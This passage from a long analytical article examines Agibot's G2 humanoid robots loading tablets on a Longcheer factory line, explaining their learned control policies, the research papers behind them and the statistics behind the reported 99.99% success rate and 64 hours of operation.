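2. It picks the next job, such as taking a finished tablet out of a cabinet, based on the state of the belt and the cabinets.
3. A neural network turns the camera images and an instruction into a short series of arm movements.
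4. Motion control software converts these movements into commands for the motor in each joint, and corrects them as the arm moves.
5. The robot exchanges messages with the cabinet, which closes its door and runs the test.

Roboticists call the network in the third step a policy, meaning any rule that maps what a robot senses to its next action. Agibot favors a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. To build a VLA, developers usually start with a model trained to connect pictures with text, then use recordings of robots at work to teach it to control a robot.

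*Learning While Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly by people who work at Agibot, describes one such model. The part that handles images and language includes a language model with two billion parameters, and a smaller network with 300 million parameters produces the movements. This network starts from random noise and refines it over several steps into an "action chunk", a sequence of joint positions that the robot carries out before it plans again. On the robots in the paper, each joint gets a new target position 30 times a second.

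Reinforcement learning is a way of training the policy, not a step in this cycle. It uses trial and error to make actions that lead to reward more likely. A robot trained this way can work a shift without doing any further learning.

### The parts Agibot connects to Longcheer

In April, Agibot credited the Nanchang installation to simulation-based validation, reinforcement learning and "on-device intelligence", which presumably means that the robot's own computer runs the policy. On the first day of the June broadcast, 证券时报 published a longer list: VLA models, reinforcement learning, perception, decision-making, navigation and whole-body control, which coordinates the arms with the rest of the robot. Agibot said it had built these abilities for electronics production lines and packaged them in a development platform, but it didn't say that the eight robots used all of them. AAP reported that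 Agibot also launched several AI models in April, but the company's June 29 announcement doesn't mention any of them.

| Part of the system | Evidence that the Longcheer line used it |
|---|---|
| Cameras and QR codes | A Longcheer manager described them at the plant |
| Messages to and from cabinets and belt | Ai Wen, an Agibot project director, described the design during the run |
| Messages to and from factory software | Press coverage mentions them for the April shift |
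| Simulation | Agibot says it shortened the work on site |
| Reinforcement learning | Agibot credits it but doesn't say which movements it trained |
| Vision-language-action model | Only on Agibot's general list |
| Whole-body control and navigation | Only on Agibot's general list |

A learned policy probably did at least part of the arm work. Li Long of Longcheer said that engineers had to train the software for each process, and Ai Wen discussed how much data the four basic movements needed. Neither remark would make much sense if the arms just repeated fixed paths. The QR codes suggest that conventional software found the stations. It seems likely that ordinary software brought the arm close to the fixture and a learned policy handled the last few centimeters, but Agibot hasn't confirmed this.

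### Learning from demonstrations and corrections

A VLA first learns to move by imitation. People steer robots through a task while a computer records the images and movements, and the network learns to reproduce the movements. Agibot released a large open dataset for this purpose, AgiBot World, in 2024, and trained its own VLA, GO-1, on it. *Genie Envisioner* (2025), a paper by Agibot's researchers, describes using the dataset to pretrain a world model, which learns to predict how a scene will change as the robot acts, and then deriving movements from that model. On an older two-armed robot, the Agibot G1, this approach did better than several VLAs.

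A well-known weakness of imitation is that errors can build up. Demonstrations mostly show a task going well, so a small mistake can put the robot in a position that none of the recordings cover, where its next movement is more likely to be wrong too.

*SOP* (2026), another Agibot paper, tests a remedy. Ten G1s stocked shelves, folded laundry and assembled boxes while sending recordings to a central computer, which kept updating one shared model and sent each new version back to the robots, usually within seconds or tens of seconds. The best results came from an algorithm called HG-DAgger, in which a person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail. The model then learns from the correction.

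The researchers started from π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model made by the American company Physical Intelligence, and pretrained it further on about 160 hours of their own data. After three hours of practice with corrections, the robots succeeded in 94 to 98% of attempts, depending on the type of task. In longer tests, the robots folded laundry and assembled boxes for more than 36 hours without getting worse.

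The paper also compares the effect of practice with that of additional demonstrations. A model pretrained on half of the data succeeded just over 57% of the time. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised this to only 61%, whereas three hours of practice with corrections raised it to 80%. The corrections were more useful because they dealt with mistakes this model was making.

More robots also made learning faster. One robot needed 174 minutes to reach 80% success at stocking shelves, but four robots sharing their experience needed 72. Agibot hasn't said whether the eight G2s in Nanchang shared data this way. If they did, each could have learned from mistakes at the other stations.

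These tests differ from factory work in important ways. People reset the scene between attempts, and the researchers left that time out when they measured speed. The objects in the shelf-stocking test also came from the same pool that the robots had trained on, so the test is a poor measure of general ability, though a robot on a tablet line also handles familiar objects all day.

### Reinforcement learning from success and failure

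HG-DAgger gets most of its value from human corrections. Reinforcement learning can also use the robot's own attempts, including the failed ones. Wang and colleagues tried this with 16 G1s on eight tasks. Four involved stocking shelves. The other four, which took three to five minutes each, were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes.

The robot received a reward of 1 if it completed the whole task and 0 if it didn't. The difficulty is to work out which of several thousand small steps deserve the credit. For this, the researchers trained a second network, the critic, to estimate Q(s, a), the value of doing action a in situation s. The critic learns by moving its estimate toward a target:

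target = r + γ^H × V(s′)

Here r is the reward received during the action chunk, s′ is the situation after it, and V(s′) is the value of that situation. H is the number of time steps in the chunk, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. If a robot packs a pair of shoes correctly, the reward first raises the value of closing the box, then of putting in the second shoe, and so on back to the start.

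The method calculates V(s′) in an unusual way. An average over past actions could hide a rare success among many failures, so the researchers trained a network to learn the whole range of values for the actions recorded in each situation, then picked a point toward the upper end. Where the values were widely spread, and the estimate therefore less certain, they picked a lower point to avoid overestimating.

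The critic then guides the policy:

new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

An action becomes more likely if the critic values it highly, and λ controls how strongly the policy responds. With λ at 1, if one action scores 0.5 higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 1.65. The formula includes the old probability to keep the policy close to movements it has already learned. Because this VLA produces movements by refining noise, the researchers couldn't apply the formula directly. They used the critic to find which small changes to a movement would raise its value, and turned these into corrections for each refinement step.

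Training began with expert demonstrations, recordings of earlier versions succeeding and failing, and sessions in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. The robots then practiced for four hours, with people stepping in when they judged it necessary, and produced about 60 robot-hours of new data. The final policy scored 95% on average. On the four long tasks it scored 91%, compared with 68% for imitation alone and 73% for HG-DAgger. The long-task scores give half credit for a step that the robot did imperfectly or got right on a second try.

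Neither paper uses the G2 or a factory job, and their success rates are far below the one Agibot reported in June. At 95%, the robots would have failed about 3,200 of their 64,828 tasks, compared with six or seven at 99.99%. The tablet job was much shorter and more regular than making tea, which must account for a large part of the gap. Fixtures, QR codes and months of repairs on site probably account for much of the rest.

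### The 2025 pilot with Longcheer

Agibot and Longcheer had worked together on reinforcement learning before the G2s arrived in Nanchang. On November 2, AgiBot (2025) announced that it had installed its "Real-World Reinforcement Learning" system on a pilot production line with Longcheer. With this system, the robot practices on the factory floor instead of in a simulator or a separate training center.

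The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) relays the company's claims that robots could learn a new skill in tens of minutes, adjust to differences in the position and size of parts, and complete every task over extended operation. CGTN's *Humanoid robots featuring RL technology debut at factories in China* (2025) gives a learning time of about 12 minutes and says the factory is in Shanghai.

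The reports don't name the algorithm or give the number of attempts behind the 100% figure. Earlier research by Luo Jianlan, Agibot's chief scientist, suggests how such a system could work. In that research, as Wang and colleagues summarize it, the robot starts from a few human demonstrations and then masters a single skill by practicing on real hardware. Training for just one skill could plausibly take minutes.

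The pilot is weak evidence about the June run, though. The Robot Report's article is about precision assembly, and Agibot described the conditions as "near-production". The company hasn't said whether it later used any of the pilot's policies to load tablets in Nanchang. The first installation there took about four months, so learning the arm movement was evidently a small part of the work.

### Practice in simulation

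Agibot also trains and tests policies in a simulator, Genie Sim 3.0. It can hold a virtual copy of a production line, called a digital twin, where engineers can try out a layout or policy before they work with the real equipment.

*Genie Sim 3.0* (2026) compares models trained on data from the simulator with models trained on real data. With 500 recorded attempts of each kind, the models trained on real data did better. But simulated data is easy to produce, and with 1,500 simulated attempts, the models trained in simulation did better on all four tasks in that comparison. Across eight tasks, models trained only in simulation scored an average of 0.83 on real robots, against 0.75 for models trained on real data.

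The paper also compares the scores of 16 models in simulation and in reality. The simulated scores accounted for about 93% of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.931), so engineers can use the simulator to pick the better of two policies without occupying a production line.

According to CnTechPost, Agibot says the digital twin cut on-site debugging from the usual months to 36 hours. That is hard to reconcile with the roughly 60 problems engineers fixed on the main line afterward, unless the 36 hours covers only connecting the robots to the line. A simulator is good for varying the position of a tablet thousands of times, but engineers won't learn from it that a cabinet can miss a command unless someone has thought to include that fault.

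### Why each job still needs engineers

Li Long told 上观新闻 that the "brain" of these robots had not reached its scaling-law moment. He was comparing them to language models, which improved predictably as companies added data and computing power, until they could do many jobs without separate training for each. Because of this, he said, Longcheer and a team of algorithm engineers have to do both pre-training and post-training for each process the robots perform.

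Pre-training gives the model general knowledge of the relevant objects and movements, and post-training adapts it to a specific station. The experiments in *SOP* suggest that both are necessary. Models with more pre-training data performed better both before and after practice, while practice corrected errors that extra demonstrations did little to reduce. Many of those errors appear only when the robot tries the actual job, so they are hard to prepare for.

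In November, the G2s took on the job of fitting speaker units, which means putting a small part into a device. This involves different contact forces and possible errors from loading a tablet. Agibot claimed that the robot needed no custom modification, and Yicai's *智元精灵G2在龙旗科技产线承担喇叭BOX安装任务并实现并线生产* (2026) also included this claim. It seems to be about the hardware and does not specify how much new training the software needed.

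Ai Wen was even blunter than Li about the technology's limits, telling 证券时报 that embodied AI had reached less than 1% of ChatGPT's intelligence. He said Agibot had perhaps a million hours of data and would need more than a hundred million for general abilities to emerge. The 1% isn't a measurement, since no common scale exists for comparing embodied AI with ChatGPT, and the hundred million hours is a guess about a threshold nobody has reached. Ai still thought the existing data was enough for the four movements of the tablet job.

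These two views are compatible because the amount of data a robot needs depends on how much variety it will encounter. A household robot may have to handle any object in any room, while a G2 at a test station repeats four movements with similar tablets and known fixtures. A fairly small set of recordings can cover most of the positions a tablet might arrive in, and every shift can add more recordings.

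The argument is weaker for rare events. More data on the four movements wouldn't have taught the robot to separate the two tablets that stacked up during the broadcast, because that isn't one of the four. Agibot could train a fifth movement for this, but many kinds of unusual events happen in a factory, each too rare to supply much data.

### The 60 problems on site

Li's figure of about 60 problems covers the period from mid-March, when the robots joined the main line, to the broadcast. Zhang attributes the same number to a longer period that begins with the robots' arrival on the secondary line in December. Li's version works out at about four problems a week. He gave three examples:

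- Robots occasionally collided after misjudging their surroundings. They stood side by side in a narrow space, so a small sensor error could send one robot's arm into space that another was using.
- A robot's estimate of its own position drifted when its surroundings changed. If the estimate is off by a few centimeters, the arm will reach for the wrong place, even if the policy is good.
- Commands got lost because two machines used mismatched protocols. A protocol is an agreed format and order for messages. If the robot and the cabinet follow different ones, a command may arrive and have no effect.

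None of Li's examples is a failure to grip a tablet or fit it into a fixture. The training may have dealt with those movements well, or Li may have picked other examples. Neither company has published a full list of the problems with their dates and severity. Such a list would show whether the problems were becoming rarer by June, which matters more than the total.

It would also help to show how much of this work Agibot has to repeat at other plants. Once engineers have fixed a protocol mismatch, the same fix should work for every cabinet of that type. Position drift depends more on the building, the lighting and what moves around the robot, so it could return in a different plant.

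### The robot as the main node

Lost commands are especially troublesome because the robot depends on the cabinet for information its cameras can't easily detect, namely whether the test has finished and whether the tablet passed. 紫牛新闻 reports that the robots and cabinets exchanged messages within milliseconds. The Financial Daily reports that in the April shift, the robot also communicated with the factory's manufacturing execution system, the software that tracks and controls production.

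On a conventional automated line, a central controller often collects signals from all the machines and controls when each one acts. The redesign Ai described makes the robot the main node instead. The robot reads the cabinets and the belt directly, so it can choose its next action and switch to another cabinet if one stops responding.

If the connection drops, the robot tries several times to restore it or falls back on earlier information so that it can keep working. Agibot hasn't published the details, but the general idea is common in computer networks. For example, if the robot sends a command to close a cabinet door and gets no confirmation, it can safely send the command again, because closing a closed door does no harm. Relying on old information is riskier, because the arm could hit a door that has closed since the last message. A safe design would limit how old the information may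 be, or have the robot check with a camera before it moves.

Ai said the two main technical advances since April were the long-term stability of the arms and better coordination among the robots, including synchronization, stable communication and shorter delays. He said the robots' and the factory's approaches to handling faults clashed because the robots' software follows the engineering tradition of cars and autonomous driving, while the factory follows that of industrial automation. Engineers therefore had to decide which machine should wait, retry or stop when something went wrong.

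The redesign didn't prevent every communication fault, as the stacked tablets showed. But the robot kept working at other stations until the cabinet recovered, which is roughly what this design should allow.

### How autonomous the robots were

"Autonomous" can describe quite different arrangements:

| Arrangement | What controls the arm | Example at a test station |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted motion | A fixed program | The arm follows the same path every time |
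| Learned policy | A trained neural network | The arm adjusts to the tablet's position |
| Remote help | Software, with a person at a distance who steps in for exceptions | The person guides the robot out of a jam |
| Teleoperation | A person at a distance | The person steers every movement |

A robot can switch between these methods during a shift. The first two need no human control, so a machine that follows a script can be completely autonomous even if it can't adapt. In its June announcement, AGIBOT described the factory environment as "not fully scripted", which does not establish how the robots' movements were generated.

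Plans for robot factories normally include remote help. *ROSA* (2026), a paper on software for running robot models in factories, describes a likely near-term arrangement in which robots do known tasks and people handle exceptions. Its example is Amazon's warehouses, where people can step in when a robot fails, is uncertain or reaches a possibly unsafe state.

Accounts differ on how much human help the Nanchang robots needed. In April, CnTechPost reported that the G2 could work around the clock "without any human intervention", while AGIBOT promised "minimal human intervention" in its own English announcement. In June, 紫牛新闻 reported that the robots needed no *continuous* human intervention. This last claim is the weakest and best fits the run, since a person did step in to separate the tablets, but it would also be true if people had helped many times a day.

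In its announcement, Agibot didn't say how many engineers were at the line, how many times they touched or restarted a robot, whether anyone could control the robots remotely, or whether engineers changed the software during the six days. Installing a better policy overnight would be reasonable, but the total would then combine the results of different systems.

Full teleoperation seems unlikely. It would probably have taken eight people steering the robots for 11 hours a day, the job is regular enough to automate, and none of the coverage suggests it. Occasional remote help is much more plausible and could be hard to notice in the totals. If a person had helped with one task in every thousand, there would have been about 65 interventions over the six days. Depending on its rules, Agibot could still have counted all of those tasks as successes.

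This affects how many people Longcheer has to employ. Supervision adds far more to the cost of each robot if a team of engineers has to stand beside eight of them than if one person can look after a hundred. A log of interventions would show how much supervision the robots needed. Agibot's researchers have kept such records before, in the experiments for both *SOP* and *Learning While Deploying*, because the robots learned from the moments when a person took control.

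## What a 99.99% success rate means

A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Agibot reported a 99.99% rate for the June run but didn't define either number. Its announcement calls the figure a "task success rate" but doesn't explain what a robot had to do to complete a task, or how the company scored a task that a person helped finish.

The definitions of "success" and "attempt" can both change the result considerably. Suppose a robot loads 1,000 tablets at one station and misplaces ten of them. It corrects nine by itself, and a person corrects the tenth. The robot's success rate is 99% if only a correct first try counts, 99.9% if the robot may correct its own mistakes, and 100% if every tablet that gets tested counts. If every pick and every placement is a separate attempt, the ten mistakes come out of 2,000 attempts and the 99% becomes 99.5%. A tablet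 that passes on the belt before the robot reaches for it might not count as an attempt at all.

Agibot's figures and one well-documented fault are enough to estimate how many failures the company counted, but they don't show which mishaps it left out.

### The open cabinet door

The coverage describes only one fault from the six days in any detail, a communication fault in which a cabinet missed a command to close its door and a person had to separate two stacked tablets. 上观新闻 has the fullest account.

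The episode took about two minutes and had no obvious effect on the section's output. The success rate fell from 100% to about 99.96%, then rose over the following days to 99.99%.

The date of the fault is less clear. ITBear科技资讯's *智元机器人6天工厂直播实录* (2026), an unsigned trade article, puts it on the afternoon of June 23, the first day. It also reports that Agibot's Ai Wen blamed a slow response from the conveyor belt and said the robot had made no mistake. A stalled cabinet and a slow belt could be parts of the same event. But the date is hard to reconcile with Agibot's first-day figures. At 10:08 that evening, 高 published the company's claim of 100% success on 3,086 tablets, and two failed tablets would have lowered that rate to 99.94%.

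The fault may have happened on June 24, or Agibot may have rounded the first day's figure to a whole number. The company may also have changed its definition of a failure during the run, at first excluding a fault in other equipment and later counting it against the robots.

### Counting back from 99.99%

A success rate that rounds to 99.99% is between 99.985% and 99.995%. That means one or two failures if Agibot counted the 17,625 tablets, or four to nine if it counted the 64,828 tasks.

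The rates from earlier in the run help to narrow this down. According to ITBear科技资讯, by the end of the fourth day the robots had handled 12,216 tablets in 45,279 tasks, with a success rate of 99.98%. Two failed tablets would fit every rate that appeared after the fault:

| Point in the run | Tablets so far | Rate with two failed tablets | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the fault | about 5,000 (inferred) | 99.96% | about 99.96% |
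| End of day four | 12,216 | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| End of day six | 17,625 | 99.99% | 99.99% |

The first row is weaker evidence than the others because no source gives the tablet count when the rate was 99.96%. Two failures produce that rate anywhere between about 4,450 and 5,700 tablets. The line must have passed through this range on June 24, the day the Jiefang Daily journalist was in the plant.

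The simplest explanation is therefore that Agibot counted tablets, and that the two stacked tablets were the only failures. Chinese reports also tend to give the success rate next to the tablet count, as 高 did for the first day and 紫牛新闻 did for all six days.

This is an inference, and Agibot's phrase "task success rate" suggests that it counted tasks instead. Counting tasks would also fit the fourth-day and final rates if seven to nine tasks failed in total. The door fault could account for seven or eight of those failures if Agibot counted all or nearly all of the four tests for both tablets as failed. Otherwise, a task count would mean that the robots had other failures that nobody reported.

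If the tablet reading is right, the success rate rose from 99.96% to 99.99% because the same two failed tablets became a smaller share of a growing total, so the rise doesn't show that the robots improved. The rate would have reached 99.99% on the fifth day, when the total passed 13,333. One more failed tablet would have lowered the headline rate to 99.98%, as would ending the broadcast after four days with the same two failures.

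### How much six days can prove

Six days of work are a sample, so a robot with a somewhat better or worse long-run failure rate could have produced the same result by luck. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates reasonably compatible with the sample. The table uses the standard exact method and converts the results to a shift of 3,000 tablets, the output AGIBOT reported in April. The task figures assume six failures, the number that gives a success rate closest to 99.99%.

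| If Agibot counted | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval | Failures per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 2 of 17,625 | 0.011% | 0.0014% to 0.041% | 0.3 (0.04 to 1.2) |
| Tasks | 6 of 64,828 | 0.009% | 0.0034% to 0.020% | 1.0 (0.4 to 2.2) |

With eight failed tasks, which would fit the fourth-day figures better, the second interval becomes 0.0053% to 0.024%.

The interval for tablets is wide. Longcheer could expect anything from about one failed tablet a month to slightly more than one every shift. Even at the highest failure rate in that range, the success rate is 99.96%, so the run is good evidence that the robots were reliable at this job under these conditions, but much weaker evidence that the last digit of 99.99% is right.

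These intervals also assume that every attempt is independent, so that one failure makes the next no more likely. The door fault broke that assumption, because the two tablets failed together for the same reason. Counting this one event as two independent failures makes the sample look more informative than it is.

Counting faults instead of tablets is safer. One fault in six days is compatible with a long-run average from about one in nine months to nearly one every working day. If each fault accounts for two failed tablets, the interval for the failure rate widens to 0.0003% to 0.063%.

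Other conditions the robots shared could make failures cluster. A software update, a worn gripper or a new tablet model might cause dozens of failures in an afternoon after weeks without any. The formulas can't account for such an event if it didn't happen in the sample.

The April broadcast's perfect score is weaker evidence of reliability than June's imperfect one. Robots completed 2,283 tasks that day without a reported error. When a sample contains no failures, statisticians divide three by the number of attempts to get a rough upper limit on the failure rate, again with 95% confidence. April's limit is 0.13%, so the true success rate could have been as low as 99.87%.

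By the same rule, a robot would need to complete about 30,000 attempts in a row without a failure, or ten shifts' worth of tablets, to show that its success rate is at least 99.99%. With two failures, it would need about 63,000 attempts, or 21 shifts.

Longcheer has probably run enough shifts since then to measure the failure rate more precisely. If the line kept to the June schedule until late November, the robots handled about 390,000 more tablets, roughly 22 times as many as in the broadcast. At the June failure rate, about 44 of these would have failed, which would narrow the interval to between 0.008% and 0.015%. But IT之家 was still repeating the June figure when Agibot announced the speaker-fitting job on November 27.

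### From one station to a whole tablet

A tablet has to get through several stations, and it can run into trouble at any of them. If the success rate at each station is p and failures are independent, the chance of passing through n stations without a failure is p^n. With four stations at 99.99% each:

0.9999 × 0.9999 × 0.9999 × 0.9999 = 0.9996

About 99.96% of tablets would have a trouble-free trip. (It's a coincidence that the rate during the run also dropped to 99.96%.) The loss is small here, but it grows quickly at lower rates:

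| Success rate at each station | Tablets with no failure at any of four stations | Tablets affected in a shift of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.96% | 1.2 |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 12 |
| 99% | 96.1% | 118 |
| 95% | 81.5% | 556 |

How often a tablet has a problem depends on what Agibot counted. If 99.99% is a rate per task, about one tablet in 2,500 has a problem somewhere in the section. If it's a rate per tablet, the figure is closer to one in 9,000, and each station must succeed about 99.997% of the time. The per-tablet reading fits the reported rates more simply, and it also makes Agibot look better.

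An affected tablet isn't necessarily lost. After the door fault, a person separated the two tablets, which could presumably be tested again. The table gives the number of tablets that need extra attention, which means extra time and labor more than lost tablets.

### Events that are hard to classify

The door fault lowered the published rate, so Agibot evidently counted it in the end. Other events could easily go either way.

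The most common problem is probably a misplaced tablet that the robot fixes by itself. When its force sensors show that a tablet is going in badly, the G2 lifts it and tries again. Zhang Long of Longcheer told Zhu that the robot relies on reinforcement learning for this step. The test then starts a few seconds late, but most people would still call that a success.

Retries can hide a lot of mistakes. If the first try works 99% of the time and an independent second try is just as good, only one placement in 10,000 fails twice, which gives a final success rate of 99.99%. Over 64,828 tasks, that would mean about 650 tablets misplaced on the first try but only six or seven final failures. Nothing in the coverage suggests that the robots needed that many retries, but the published rate doesn't rule it out.

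Factories normally distinguish first-pass yield, the share of items that come out right without any rework, from final yield, which is often much higher. Agibot uses first-pass yield for its own suppliers. Yao Maoqing told 上观新闻 that the first-pass rate for an important G2 part had risen from under 60% to more than 95%. A first-pass rate for the robots would show how often they needed retries to reach 99.99%.

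Suppose instead that the robot's arm meets unexpected resistance and the robot stops before anything breaks. A worker then checks the station and restarts the robot. It has stopped safely, as it should, but it hasn't loaded the tablet. A company could record this as a failure, or cancel the attempt and leave it out of the total. The second method would raise the success rate of a robot that abandoned difficult attempts.

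SEMI E10, a semiconductor industry standard, distinguishes an "assist", where a machine needs outside help to resume but no new parts, from a failure that needs repair. The stacked tablets would most likely count as an assist. Agibot could report the number of assists and failures, along with the average number of tablets between them.

Whether faults in other equipment should count depends on what the success rate is meant to measure. Ai Wen had a reasonable point about the June fault, since the robot's arm did nothing wrong. A rate meant to judge only the arm and its software could leave the fault out, and on the published evidence it would then be 100%. But Longcheer bought a working test section, so the fault matters to it whichever machine was responsible. The robot was also the main node in the station's communications, so a lost message between robot and cabinet isn't clearly the fault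 of the cabinet alone. Agibot let the rate fall, which was the stricter and more useful choice, at least for this event.

The success rate may not fall when a good tablet fails its test because the robot placed it badly in the fixture. The robot responds correctly to the failed test by putting the tablet with the defective ones, so every step it can check has gone as planned. If this happened to one tablet in 1,000, there would have been about 18 cases in six days, and the success rate could still have been 99.99%. Longcheer could detect the problem by retesting the rejects and comparing the results with those of tablets that people had loaded.

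In October, Agibot introduced a measure that settles some of these questions. 齐's *具身下半场怎么打？智元用一场发布会，给出了自己的答案* (2026), an article for the technology site 雷锋网, explains that the company calls it the "Worken" and calculates it like this:

Worken = active robots × hours of autonomous work × output efficiency

Robots that are broken, offline or under maintenance don't count as active, and time under remote control doesn't count as autonomous. Output efficiency is 1.0 when a robot produces as much acceptable work in an hour as a standard worker. At the launch, co-founder Peng Zhihui showed a live display of these hours that included the loading robots at Longcheer.

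These rules are stricter than anything Agibot published in June, particularly on remote control. But the Worken measures the amount of work, so it's a poor measure of reliability. If two robots work at the same speed and one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.01%, their scores differ by only about 1%, even though the first leaves workers with a hundred times as many failures to clear up.

### How reliable the robots need to be

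Li Long of Longcheer told 上观新闻 that he was very satisfied with a success rate of 99.9%. That rate would mean ten times as many failures as the robots had in June, and AGIBOT claimed to exceed it in its April announcement. In a shift of 3,000 tablets, it would mean three failed tablets, or about 11 failed tasks.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much disruption each failure causes. Suppose each failed tablet stops the whole line for two minutes while 50 people wait. These numbers are only illustrative, though Li did say that dozens of people work before and after the robots. At a 99% success rate, the waiting would add up to 50 hours of labor per shift, and the line would be stopped for one hour in eleven. The waiting would fall to five hours at 99.9% and half an hour at 99.99%.

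In June, the fault didn't stop the line because the robot moved to other stations while the cabinet recovered. Working around a fault can therefore help as much as avoiding one. If each failed tablet takes only two minutes of one person's time, even a 99% success rate requires just an hour of labor per shift, and Li's 99.9% looks more than good enough.

Agibot has a more demanding target. According to ITBear科技资讯, Ai Wen said that the G2 had been through more than 3,000 hours of continuous operation in tests, and that the aim was one fault a month, quickly resolved. The article doesn't make clear whether this is for each robot or for the whole section. One fault in six days is roughly five a month. That would beat a target of one per robot, which would allow eight faults a month across the eight robots, but it would be about five times a target of one for the whole section.

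The best-known benchmark in manufacturing is Six Sigma, a quality method that Motorola developed in the 1980s. Its goal is no more than 3.4 defects per million opportunities, or a success rate of 99.99966%. A rate of 99.99% means 100 failures per million, about 30 times as many. The comparison is loose because Six Sigma is mainly about defects in the product, and a tablet that reaches the customer with a dead speaker is much more serious than one that someone has to put back on a belt. The Six Sigma goal would be a fairer standard for the number of defective tablets that the section passes as good, which neither company has published.

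A more direct benchmark would be the error rate of the people who loaded the cabinets before the robots. People also drop tablets, seat them badly and put them in the wrong pile, and some of the G2's failures would have happened with a human worker too, since a cabinet can fail to respond to a command whoever gives it. Longcheer probably has some record of how often workers' attempts failed, but the accounts of the run don't include one. Without it, we can't tell whether the robots' 99.99% success rate is better or worse than the workers' rate.

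### Other robots with learned skills

A 99.99% success rate is very high by the standards of recent robotics. In the Agibot research papers *SOP* and *Learning While Deploying*, robots trained with human corrections or reinforcement learning mostly scored between 91% and 98%. Newer company figures are similar. 齐 reports that Agibot and Tsinghua University developed a training module in which robots practice on the cases they have failed, and that 100 robots training together went from about 50% success to 98%. A two-legged Agibot robot controlled by a vision-language-action model also reached 98% selling goods in Chengdu.

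If each of the four stations had a 98% success rate, about 230 of the 3,000 tablets in a shift would have a failure at one or more of them. That 2% failure rate per station is 200 times the rate in the June run.

Part of this gap comes from the length of the tasks. If a 20-step task succeeds 95% of the time, each step must work about 99.74% of the time. That is a failure rate of about 0.26% per step, still about 26 times as high as 0.01%.

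Robots in other factories are a closer comparison. ITBear科技资讯 reports a 99% success rate for robots from the Chinese company UBTech at Foxconn and BYD plants, where they work at about half the speed of a person. It also reports a rate of more than 99% for robots from 千寻智能 (Spirit AI) that plug in connectors at a CATL battery factory. Each figure gets one line in an unsigned article that doesn't give the number of attempts or define a failure. Plugging in a connector is also probably harder than laying a flat tablet in a fixture that fits it. The figures therefore don't show that the G2 is a hundred times more reliable than its competitors.

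Agibot's robots succeed much less often when the work is irregular. In one test in a real convenience store, 齐 reports, a shelf hook was blocked and the robot succeeded on only 20% of single tries. Training raised that to more than 80%. At 80%, a robot allowed three tries will succeed 99.2% of the time if the tries are independent, so whether the success rate allows retries matters even more here than in Nanchang.

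On November 2 and 3, six G2s worked in a convenience store for a 24-hour broadcast, which Agibot presented as the end of their probation. They had to handle soft bags and hard bottles, make coffee, and serve customers who interrupted or changed their orders. According to 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), they completed 1,730 tasks and four of the six passed. The judges looked at time on duty, customers served, performance across four shifts and customer ratings, so the result can't be converted into a success rate. The event was partly entertainment, with guests playing difficult customers. Still, two of the six robots did not pass, even though the group did far fewer tasks in 24 hours than the nearly 11,000 that the eight G2s in Nanchang did in an average shift.

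## How long and how fast the robots worked

The robots in Nanchang worked the factory's hours, from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., so their longest possible continuous stretch was 11 hours. Agibot's figure of "more than 64 hours" is the total for six of these days, an average of about 10 hours and 40 minutes a day.

### Where the idea of nonstop work came from

In June, Agibot wrote of "more than 64 hours of operation". In July, it changed this to "more than 64 hours of cumulative continuous operation", which could mean either the total of separate periods or a single period without gaps.

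Some news reports described the robots' work as nonstop. According to the headline of iXBT.com's *Люди так не могут* (2026), from a Russian technology site, a G2 worked for almost three days without a break, which is the length of 64 continuous hours. But a nonstop run that started at 8 a.m. on June 23 would have ended at midnight on June 25, with three days of the broadcast still to come. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* describes the work as "24/7", which would require about 131 hours from the first morning to the last evening, twice Agibot's total. 紫牛新闻 also refers to six days of uninterrupted work, but the same article reports that the robots kept the factory's standard hours, so "uninterrupted" can only mean that they didn't skip a day.

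Two larger totals are harder to explain. Robotics 24/7's *AGIBOT rolls off 15,000th robot from production line* (2026) gives about 100 hours of factory livestreaming in late June, the same figure as The Robot Report. Adding Agibot's earlier factory broadcasts, three hours in July 2025 and eight in April 2026, to the June run gives only about 77 hours. Leitech gives 140 hours of live broadcast, which looks like a mislabeled figure from April. Yi's report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *Rare marathon livestream proves China’s smart factory robot ready to work, dependably*, gives 140 hours as the robot's total working time on the line by the end of the eight-hour April stream.

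The 64-hour figure fits the schedule much better. Six 11-hour days make 66 hours, and 高 passed on a first-day total of about 10 hours and 13 minutes, which is close to a full shift.

The robots worked 64 hours over six days rather than continuously, and the line stood still for 13 hours between shifts. That was enough time to charge batteries, clean grippers, restart computers and recalibrate a robot that had lost track of its position. Some faults build up slowly, such as a drifting position estimate or an overheating motor, and a nightly pause can clear them before they cause trouble. The run is therefore good evidence that the robots could get through an 11-hour day six times, but weaker evidence for AGIBOT's April claim that the system "supports 24/7 autonomous operation".

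A G2 can't run for 11 hours on one charge. According to Zhu, the factory could change a robot's batteries every four hours or run it from a power cable. Each robot would have needed at least two battery changes per shift, or at least 96 in total for the eight robots over the six days. A cable avoids these stops but limits how far the robot can drive. The coverage doesn't make clear which method the robots used.

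### Four measures of running time

Agibot's announcements mix several measures that engineers keep apart:

| Measure | Meaning | Likely value for the June run |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous running | The longest stretch without a stop | 11 hours at most |
| Cumulative hours | All working time added together | 64 for the section, or 512 if each robot's hours count separately |
| Availability | The share of scheduled time in which a machine is able to work | About 97%, if the missing two hours were downtime |
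| Mean time between failures | Working time divided by the number of failures | 64 section hours, with one known fault |

A machine can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Suppose two machines are each down for 4% of an 11-hour shift, or about 26 minutes. One stops once, while the other stops 60 times for 26 seconds each. They have the same availability, but the second needs someone nearby all day.

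Availability depends on how often a machine fails and how long each repair takes:

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

The communication fault in June interrupted a robot's work at one cabinet for about two minutes. The formula gives an availability of 99.95% for one such fault in 64 hours. The table lists 97%, so the known fault accounts for almost none of the two missing hours.

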